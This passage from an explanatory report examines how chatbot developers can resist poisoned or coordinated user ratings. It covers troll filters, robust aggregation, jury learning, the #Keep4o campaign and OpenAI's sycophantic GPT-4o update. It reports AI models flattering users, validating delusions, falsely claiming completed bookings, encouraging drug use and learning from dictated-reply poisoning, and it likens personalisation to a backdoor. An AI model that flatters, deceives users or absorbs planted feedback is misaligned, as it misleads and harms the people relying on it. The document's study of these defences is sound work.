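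X has started to use community ratings in this way, at least for notes. In February 2026 it began letting experienced volunteers ask an AI to draft a note, which others could then rate and help improve. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X's Keith Coleman describing this as "continuous learning from community feedback". *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also lets outside AI programs submit notes, with larger quotas for programs whose notes succeed more often. Human raters still decide which notes appear. According to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

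Early results for AI-written notes are mixed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which raters across the political range found AI-written notes more helpful than human ones. Yet a smaller share of AI notes than of human notes (18%) reached helpful status. AI notes were also judged "not helpful" less often (1.1%, against 4.1% of human notes). The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which probably explains some of the difference.

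These projects all concern short notes that many people rate. Since most chatbot replies have only one reader, a developer would probably have to use a model to predict how other users would rate them. Users may also disagree about a recipe's length or tone for reasons unrelated to politics. The developer could add more viewpoint scales to the formula, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the formula might then bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes.

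## Telling bad faith from sincere but unusual preferences

A median or a bridging formula can limit what liars gain without anyone having to identify them. A developer who uses filters or trust scores has to decide who is lying, and often can't tell from ratings alone.

Suppose most users prefer detailed replies to short ones. Vera sincerely prefers short replies, so she votes for the shorter one every time. Tom likes detailed replies, but he votes against whatever most people prefer because he enjoys spoiling the data. On 40 pairs of replies that differ only in length, Vera and Tom cast identical votes. A developer who wants to know whether one of them is a troll can use Bayes' rule:

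odds of a troll after the votes = odds before × P(votes if a troll) / P(votes if an outlier)

Tom and Vera were equally likely to vote this way, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Another thousand votes about length wouldn't change them either. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that more data of the same kind can't solve it. A few checked answers can resolve the label-swap problem in trust scores, but they don't help here because nobody can look up whether a short reply is better.

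Most tests of troll filters can't detect when a filter mistakes a sincere user for a troll. In Ju and colleagues' SafetyMix benchmark, a sincere user with the opposite idea of what is offensive would have the same record as a troll who flips every label, so a filter would score better for removing that user. Experiments that flip votes in a public dataset have the same limitation, because the researchers treat the original votes as correct.

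### Who a filter removes

Suppose 10,000 users rate a chatbot's replies, of whom 200 are trolls and 1,000 are honest outliers. A filter removes 80% of the trolls, 30% of the outliers and 2% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but they would seem good for a real filter.

| | Users | Removed | Share of all removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | 200 | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| Honest outliers | 1,000 | 300 | 47% | 700 |
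| Everyone else | 8,800 | 176 | 28% | 8,624 |
| Total | 10,000 | 636 | 100% | 9,364 |

Three-quarters of the people the filter removes are honest. Even if it spared every outlier, it would still remove more ordinary users than trolls, because ordinary users outnumber trolls 44 to 1. Counting the 40 trolls it misses, the filter makes 516 mistakes, compared with 200 if nobody were removed.

The filter can also make the data less accurate. Suppose the honest outliers all prefer short replies, all other honest users prefer detailed ones, and the trolls vote for short ones out of spite. Among honest users, 10.2% prefer short replies. The estimate from the votes is 12.0% without the filter, which is 1.8 points too high, and 7.9% with it, which is 2.3 points too low.

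The filter is much more useful when the trolls concentrate on a question that few others answer. In the salt cod example, if the same filter caught 80% of the 200 planted votes, and the five honest voters for the wrong answer counted as outliers, the 205–45 majority for the wrong answer would shrink to roughly a tie at 44 votes each.

### How much honest raters disagree

This calculation depends heavily on the number of outliers, which is large on some subjects. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research on a dataset of online comments in which, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed with a verdict that a comment was toxic, even after a correction for random errors. In another study it cites, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they judged.

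Some of this disagreement correlates with annotators' social groups. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. They also describe a 2022 study by Davani and colleagues, who trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately instead of a single majority label.

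Group membership explains only part of why raters disagree. Ivey and colleagues trained models on ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators who had given their age, race, gender and education. Estimating a separate rating for each group improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. When the team read the comments, they found that people disagreed about, for example, whether encouragement containing a swear word is offensive. A developer who knew every user's background would therefore still fail to recognise many sincere users with unusual preferences.

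### What quality filters removed in practice

To measure how often filters remove the wrong people, researchers need ratings from individuals and independent evidence of who was cheating. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that had both. In one, 123 annotators judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful. The other was an opinion survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The people who collected the data had marked 15% of the annotators in the first and 19% in the second as spammers, based on their answers and other evidence such as failed attention checks.

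Fleisig and colleagues then ranked the annotators with three common methods and removed the lowest-ranked ones, a few at a time. MACE, which is related to the Dawid–Skene method, assumes that each item has a true answer and estimates how often each person gives it. CrowdTruth scores people by how well they agree with others and adjusts for ambiguous items. The third method uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance.

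On the opinion survey, no method at any setting classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the chatbot conversations, MACE and Cohen's kappa beat that baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they were most accurate at 2–4%. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody, and it reduced the variety of opinion the most. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average ratings generally moved further from those of the genuine annotators. The researchers conclude that the methods often remove people who disagree instead of spammers.

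The spammers were hard to find because most of them rated much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters look for random answers. Someone who says "No" to every question agrees with the majority whenever the majority says no, and can easily score higher on agreement than a thoughtful dissenter.

Unlike trolls, paid spammers mostly want to finish quickly. A troll who reversed the majority's ratings would have very low agreement with others, so these methods would probably catch the troll more easily than a lazy worker, but they would catch Vera just as easily. The evidence also comes from only two datasets, and the spammer labels are judgements that could be wrong.

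### The same mistake in federated learning

A similar problem arises in federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only its changes to the model, which a server combines with the others. Any participant might be faulty or hostile, so many systems use a "robust" rule that ignores or reduces changes unlike the rest.

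*Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested what such rules do to honest participants with unusual data. An attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, while ten honest participants had correctly labelled photographs of the same airline's planes. A rule called Krum, which selects the change most similar to its neighbours, never selected a change from the attacker or from any of the ten. A milder version occasionally accepted their changes, but only when several of the ten took part in the same round. In another test, Krum rejected an honest participant who had 588 correctly labelled photographs of a different airline's planes, and the finished model was poor at recognising that airline's planes.

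Large participants can be unusual too. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules for combining participants' changes to a model, using medical data from groups of four or six hospitals or regions. On heart disease data, the robust rules that ignored hospital size reduced the influence of the smallest hospital, with 30 patients, to between a half and two-thirds of an equal share. On skin lesion data, the largest centre's changes were among the least typical, and two of the rules cut its influence to less than half of an equal share, although it held 53% of the images.

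Losing honest data can do more damage than an attack. When that skin-lesion centre turned hostile in Malkani's tests, four robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 points of accuracy because its honest images were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the data it sent instead. This is an extreme case, since few groups of chatbot users supply half of all ratings. Diagnoses also have right answers, so the hospitals differed in their patients rather than their preferences.

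*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), which analyses one such rule, warns that filtering out outliers may "inadvertently discard minority perspectives". *FUSE* (2026) deals with systems that deliberately give more weight to participants whom the model serves badly. These participants' changes to the model become larger for a legitimate reason, and the server can't distinguish them by size from an attacker's exaggerated ones. The paper's proposed solution uses a small set of trusted examples, so it too depends on information from outside the suspect data.

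### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep unusual ratings and model the disagreement. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that current training methods too often treat disagreement as noise when it reflects valid, conflicting views.

With jury learning, the developer must choose whose views count. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six men and six women. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages.

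Eighteen moderators of online communities were asked to design juries, and 16 of the designs could be analysed. On average, these contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original annotators would have supplied. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, which tended to be ones that already divided annotators. The model predicted the chosen jurors' individual ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

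Trolls could exploit the jury system by claiming to belong to a small group. Suppose the developer reserves two of the twelve seats for a group that includes 100 of 10,000 users. If 42 trolls falsely claim membership, more than half of the juries will include at least one of them, so taking the median of the 100 juries no longer removes their influence. One troll among twelve jurors moves the average by only a twelfth of the difference between the troll's rating and an honest one, but that could decide a close case. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their data rely on how people describe themselves, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist model.

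NUTMEG goes further than jury learning in trying to separate bad ratings from honest disagreement. It assumes that every group has its own correct answer to each question and that each annotator either gives their group's answer or "spams" according to a personal habit. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore keeps a good score.

In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But NUTMEG needs plenty of ratings from each group. With a minority of 30%, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on that group's views, but with a minority of 10%, even 15 were too few. The simulations also tested only spammers who answered at random. If trolls all claimed to belong to the same group, outnumbered its real members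 and reversed every rating, NUTMEG would presumably treat them as competent members of a group with opposite views.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each reply and needs no information about groups. It represents the range as either an average and a spread or a probability for each of several score levels. A reply that sometimes beats very good replies and sometimes loses to very poor ones gets a wide range, a sign that people may disagree about it. The developer can then train the chatbot to do well at the low end of the range, so that it avoids replies some users would find terrible.

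This caution could give trolls a veto, because the method reveals disagreement without showing whether it is sincere. Suppose the model recovers every user's score exactly and the developer maximises the score at the 1st percentile. If 2% of users are trolls who vote down a good reply, that percentile falls among them, so the reply gets the trolls' low score. Using the 10th percentile would make trolls matter far less, because it corresponds to roughly the 8th percentile among honest users. But honest minorities smaller than 8% would lose their protection too.

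### Evidence that could separate the two

When a rater disagrees with most people about taste, it is useful to check whether they agree on questions where taste hardly matters. For example, if Vera and Tom also rated replies about train times, Vera would prefer short but correct replies, whereas Tom would vote for the wrong ones.

Suppose we test the 200 trolls and 1,000 outliers from the earlier example, so the odds that each person is a troll are 1 to 5. Trolls rate 80% of factual replies wrongly on purpose, and outliers rate 5% wrongly by mistake. One wrong rating multiplies the odds by 16, which gives a 76% chance that the person is a troll. A second raises it to 98%. This works much better than using the votes about length, but it would not catch strategic users and campaign members, who have no reason to lie about trains.

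The choice of check questions matters too. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took its hidden checks from posts on which annotators from every country in the study had agreed, so that nobody failed because of a contested opinion. Each annotator had to pass all four checks, including two explicit instructions to choose a particular label. This is fairly strict, since an honest person who slips on 5% of checks has a 19% chance of failing at least one.

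Some groups may also fail attention checks more often than others. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) left out these checks partly because earlier studies had found that they cause young and less educated people to be underrepresented in the data. People also sometimes fail the checks on purpose because they find them controlling. A check meant to spare honest people with unusual answers can therefore exclude other honest people.

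Users' actions after a reply may be better evidence of their sincerity than their ratings. If someone votes down a recipe as useless and then asks for a shopping list for it, the vote looks doubtful. But sincere users may follow a poor recipe because they have no better one, and people who praise a harmful answer may well act on it. A developer would have to measure how often sincere users behave in these ways before judging anyone's sincerity by their actions.

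Another option is to ask annotators for their reasons. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in their own words. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. In all, they removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks of various kinds. Requiring explanations probably worked better against lazy annotators than it would against determined trolls, who can now get a chatbot to write a convincing reason in seconds. Checks for AI use can also flag honest people who need help writing in a second language.

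The reason a user gives for a rating is more useful for interpreting the rating than for judging whether the user is sincere. If a user votes down a carbonara recipe and adds "I'm vegan", the developer can train the chatbot to suggest vegan recipes to vegans. Even if the user was lying, the vote then does no harm to anyone else, because the chatbot learns only that the recipe doesn't suit vegans, which is true.

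Appeals could correct some of the remaining mistakes. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what honest participants can lose when a system mistakes them for attackers, including their reputation, payments and future work. A chatbot user loses less and may never learn that the company ignores their ratings, so few would appeal. Notifying removed users would also alert the trolls. The company could instead review a sample of removed users itself. Reviewing all 636 in the example would take about 106 hours at ten minutes each. For a chatbot with 100 million raters and the same removal rates, it would take over a million hours, so the company could estimate the error rate from a sample but its staff couldn't correct every mistake.

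### #Keep4o

Even if a developer could tell that every user was sincere, it would still have to decide how much weight to give an organised group. The best-known example is #Keep4o. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so they may not represent the users who were affected. Lai also found that posts complaining of lost choice used the language of rights more often, but presents this only as an association.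 The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) overstates the finding when it says the study "proves" that the protest was a predictable reaction to coercion.

The protest returned in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The movement collected more than 1,070 testimonials, surveyed 604 people and called for a mass cancellation of subscriptions. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to recreate the model on their own computers. This effort is strong evidence of sincerity, because trolls seldom spend weeks rebuilding something they don't want.

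There is no public evidence that the campaign used ChatGPT's feedback buttons. The press release mentions support tickets, letters and videos, but neither it nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions any effort to coordinate thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Lai's data are posts on X, which don't record what people clicked in ChatGPT. The documented campaign was a public protest, though some members probably did rate replies.

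The protest still influenced the product. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said it took into account users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of the newer models can choose a friendly tone and adjust the warmth. These settings gave people who wanted a warmer chatbot some of what they asked for, whereas a campaign of ratings on a shared model might have imposed that warmth on everyone else too.

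Such a campaign could have had a large effect. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people out of 100 million. The movement objects that the percentage counts free users, who had no access to the model. Suppose 1% of the 100 million users rate one reply a day, and so do all 100,000 supporters. The supporters would then provide about 9% of the ratings, roughly 90 times their share of users, without lying or opening fake accounts.

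### Contamination or legitimate voice

Research on algorithmic collective action treats this kind of influence as something users may reasonably want. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study groups whose members agree to change their own data so that a company's model learns what they want. In the simplest version of the theory, members add a distinctive signal to their data, such as an unusual phrase, and always pair it with the answer they want. If the company's model fits its data as well as possible, then:

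success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Success is how often the model gives the group's answer when the signal is present. The group supplies a share α of the data, and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly everyone else's data favours a different answer. Suppose the group supplies 1% of the data and Δ is 1. If one in 10,000 of the other examples contains the signal, the group succeeds at least 99% of the time. If one in 200 does, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 50%.

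Hardt and colleagues conclude that very small groups can exert significant control over a model. In their experiments with language models trained on freelancers' CVs, success grew rapidly with the share of workers who took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*. Freelancers can rewrite their CVs, but chatbot users can mostly only rate what the chatbot has written, so the numbers don't carry over directly. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds that members' mistakes weaken a campaign, especially mistakes in the labels. Organisers may therefore do better with a small group that follows the plan carefully than with a large, careless one.

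A coordinated feedback campaign is mathematically much the same as data poisoning, and the dispute is over who is entitled to run one. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places collective action alongside data strikes, in which users withhold data to put pressure on a company. One argument for such campaigns is that a company can change a product people rely on without consulting them, and individual users have little power to object. Lai cites research showing that collective protest is more likely when people have few other ways to be heard and would lose a lot by leaving. A developer who deleted every coordinated rating would silence these users when they had the most to say.

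The case against acting on organised users' feedback is that other users have interests too. Organised users are seldom a fair sample, and the people their proposal would hurt may not know about the campaign. Ratings are also supposed to reflect how good an answer is. If a #Keep4o supporter with a sincere grievance votes down a correct answer from GPT-5 to get GPT-4o back, the rating is false, and training on it would teach the chatbot that the answer was bad.

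This second argument is convincing about false ratings but much less so about honest ones. A supporter who votes down a GPT-5 reply because they find it cold is giving the feedback the button is meant to collect, whether or not a group suggested it. The developer can reasonably keep that vote without treating the group's turnout as a measure of how many users agree. To measure that, it could ask a random sample of all users the same question.

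## Limiting what feedback can change

A developer who can't tell trolls from sincere users can still limit how much any rating changes the chatbot. Such limits also guard against sincere feedback that makes a model worse, as users' ratings probably did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

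In the first of two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had looked good separately, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

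The preference for agreement can be quite weak in users' votes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim. The winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of them and less agreeable in 19.8%. That 8.6-point gap widened to 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these votes, but training can turn a weak preference into a habit, as it did with "bye" at Meta.

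The GPT-4o case shows that ordinary ratings can help change a major chatbot so much in one update that the company withdraws the update. It doesn't show how much the ratings did by themselves, since neither post-mortem compares the update with a version trained without them. Some of the problem may predate the update, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

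OpenAI reported no bad faith, and most of the ratings presumably came from people who liked what they read. A troll filter would have kept nearly all of these ratings, and the people who gave them would have had high trust scores if the scores were based on agreement with other users. The case therefore doesn't show how many dishonest ratings it takes to change a chatbot.

### Sending complaints to trained raters

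The strictest limit is to keep users' ratings out of training, use complaints only to choose which replies trained raters examine, and train on the raters' verdicts. In the salt cod example, 200 planted complaints would send the correct answer to the raters 200 times. If the raters knew that salt cod needs soaking, the campaign would end up strengthening the correct answer.

The campaign could still waste the raters' time. At five minutes each, 200 complaints would take almost 17 hours, though the developer could reduce this by examining only a few per topic. Paid annotation produced better reward models than raw ratings for BlenderBot 3, so paying raters may be worth the money. A less visible drawback is that the raters' tastes replace the users', which disadvantages honest users with unusual tastes. Because few people complain about flattery they enjoy, the raters would also need a random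 sample of replies that nobody complained about.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, which led staff to check its replies for verbal tics. They found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%.

A developer could save money by using a language model as the reviewer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports a test of this with simulated users who rewarded harmful replies. Before each round of training, GPT-4o mini removed the conversations it judged harmful. The filtering helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot's booking tool kept failing. There, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than the false claims of having made the booking that it learned without the reviewer.

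In that experiment, users' ratings still determined which of the remaining replies the training reinforced. Replacing the ratings with trained raters' judgments should be safer, but apparently no one has published a test of this against planted complaints.

### Capping users and excluding dictated replies

A cap on each user's total weight limits what one busy account can do. If a user has given n ratings and the cap is c, each rating gets a weight of:

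weight = min(1, c/n)

Suppose c is 5, and the 50 honest salt cod voters have each rated 20 replies. Each of their votes then has a weight of 0.25, so the 45 correct votes count as 11.25 and the five wrong ones as 1.25. An attacker who casts 200 votes from one account adds only 5 to the wrong side, so the correct answer stays ahead.

But ten new accounts with one vote each would keep their full weight and produce a tie, which would take 40 such accounts without the cap. A cap on total ratings can therefore help an attacker with many accounts, because it reduces the influence of honest regulars. Allowing each account one vote per topic would raise the number needed for a tie back to 40, if the developer could sort ratings into topics. The influence limiter avoids the problem by giving new accounts very little weight, but this also reduces the influence of honest newcomers.

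Per-user caps also don't limit how many people in a campaign submit ratings. If every #Keep4o supporter rated as often as other raters did, a cap would leave the group's share of the ratings unchanged. There seem to be no published tests of such caps against poisoned feedback in preference tuning.

Excluding ratings on replies whose wording the user dictated would block the main attack in LLM Hypnosis. Hillel and colleagues told the model to flip a coin and reply with one given sentence for heads and another for tails, then rewarded the false sentence. A filter that looked for coin flips would miss their other versions, which used a random bit or a game and worked about as well. Measuring how much of the reply's wording was already in the prompt would be better.

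This would also exclude honest feedback on proofreading and editing, where the reply repeats most of the user's text. An attacker might get around it by writing the false claim in another language and asking for a translation. Someone who wanted to make a chatbot ruder or more careless might not need to dictate its replies, because they could wait for a bad one and praise it. Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences but test none.

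### Keeping fixed rewards in charge

A developer can also train on users' ratings but give them less weight than rewards that users can't influence. Suppose each reply gets three scores from 0 to 1, weighted 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for hearts from users. Hearts can then add at most 0.1, so they can't change which of two equally helpful replies scores higher overall if the safety scores differ by more than a third of a point. With a weight of 0.3, hearts could offset even the largest possible difference in safety scores.

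Meta used these weights, but they gave looser protection because each reward had its own prompts. The safety reward scored replies to hostile prompts, while the heart reward scored replies to prompts from ordinary use. Han and colleagues found that helpfulness fell by 4% with a heart weight of 0.1 and by 16% with 0.3. Safety fell somewhat in both cases, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, which should prevent needless goodbyes.

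Fixed rewards protect only against faults they can detect. A safety reward is unlikely to penalise advice to cook salt cod without soaking it, and a helpfulness reward may not detect that the advice is wrong. Han and colleagues didn't plant any dishonest ratings, so they didn't measure how well the safety reward resists an attack.

The simulated-user study tested another way to give safety priority: mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these examples did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations. But they improved its scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

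Yang and colleagues came closest to directly testing a defense against planted votes. Their penalty for moving away from the starting model more than halved the effect of targeted flips, but it also limited how much the model improved when there was no attack.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a fixed reward that penalized flattery. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large improvements on a known fault, but they don't show whether the training would still work if people deliberately rewarded flattery.

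Feedback also has a more confined role in GPT-5, where it helps train the router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers a question. Planted ratings in its training data might make the router choose the less suitable model, but they couldn't teach either model a false claim.

### Giving users their own version

If a user's feedback affects only their own version of the assistant, a troll can't spoil anyone else's. Strategic users also lose their reason to lie, because a false report would only give them worse replies. Vera would get short answers without having to prove that she meant her votes, and Tom's spiteful votes for short answers would shorten only the replies he gets himself.

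When feedback changes the chatbot only for the person who gave it, the main drawback is that users stop benefiting from one another's corrections. Someone who corrected wrong advice on salt cod, for example, would fix it only for themselves. Most people also rate responses too rarely to train a personal model, so a developer would probably have to rely on a written profile or a memory of past chats.

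Such profiles can make models more likely to agree when they shouldn't, even without ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, with and without a paragraph describing the user. On average, a matching profile increased how often the models wrongly agreed by 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. Even without a profile, models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those from the most open users. Training on thumbs-up ratings from users who seem closed to disagreement would probably make this worse.

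Personalisation therefore protects other users much better than it protects the person giving the feedback. In the simulated therapy conversations, the users encouraged to take drugs were the ones who rewarded that encouragement. The researchers compare personalisation to a backdoor, because the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users and general tests can miss it. Other people can still get hurt if someone trains a personal assistant to help with a crime. A developer would need to apply its fixed safety rules to every personalised version.

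Containment can also fail if the versions share a model. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which wrote only 2.5% of replies but produced 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's replies as training examples. This reward came from the company, but feedback from one group of users could presumably spread in the same way. Keeping that feedback in a profile or in separate parameters would be safer, provided the developer didn't use the resulting replies to train the shared model.

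### Testing an update and undoing it

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Users in the trial had come back to that version more often, and management approved it.

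A release test based on user feedback is vulnerable to the same manipulation as training on that feedback. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in real hearts. They recommend using the prediction to help block bad releases, but only alongside other checks, because it mostly rewards a positive tone. If a campaign had corrupted the ratings, the prediction could favour the corrupted model.

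Independent tests can also miss a narrow attack. If salt cod were as rare in ordinary use as in the honest votes, 10,000 random prompts would have about a 60% chance of including no question about it. In the simulated-user study, when only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the manipulative model and the original.

Undoing an update works best when the fault is obvious. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, but a false claim about salt cod could last for months. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, which would be about 14 between a Thursday and a Sunday. The earlier version a company restores may also have faults, as The Decoder reports of the March version of ChatGPT.

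Going back to an earlier model also leaves any planted ratings in the company's records, where the next training run could use them again. The goblin problem shows how a fault can persist after a company tries to remove it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

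### What OpenAI promised

In its two post-mortems, OpenAI promised changes to training, testing and the choices available to users. The GPT-5 system card documents some of the follow-up. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers an October 2025 update with new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same month a personality more like GPT-4o's for users who wanted one.

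| Promise | What is known since |
|---|---|
| Train models away from flattery | GPT-5's training included a sycophancy score |
| Test for flattery before release | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 |
| Broaden its evaluations | It added tests in October 2025 |
| Offer several personalities | It did, and later retired Nerdy |
| Block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good | Unclear whether it has blocked any |
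| Give much more weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear how it measures this |
| Add an optional early testing phase and seek wider public input | Unclear from these documents |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Unclear how consistently it does so |

The promise about long-term satisfaction matters most for user feedback and is the hardest to check. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, and that in October 2025 OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, so return rates are a poor measure of satisfaction. OpenAI was still working on flattery in October 2026, when PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that the company was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.
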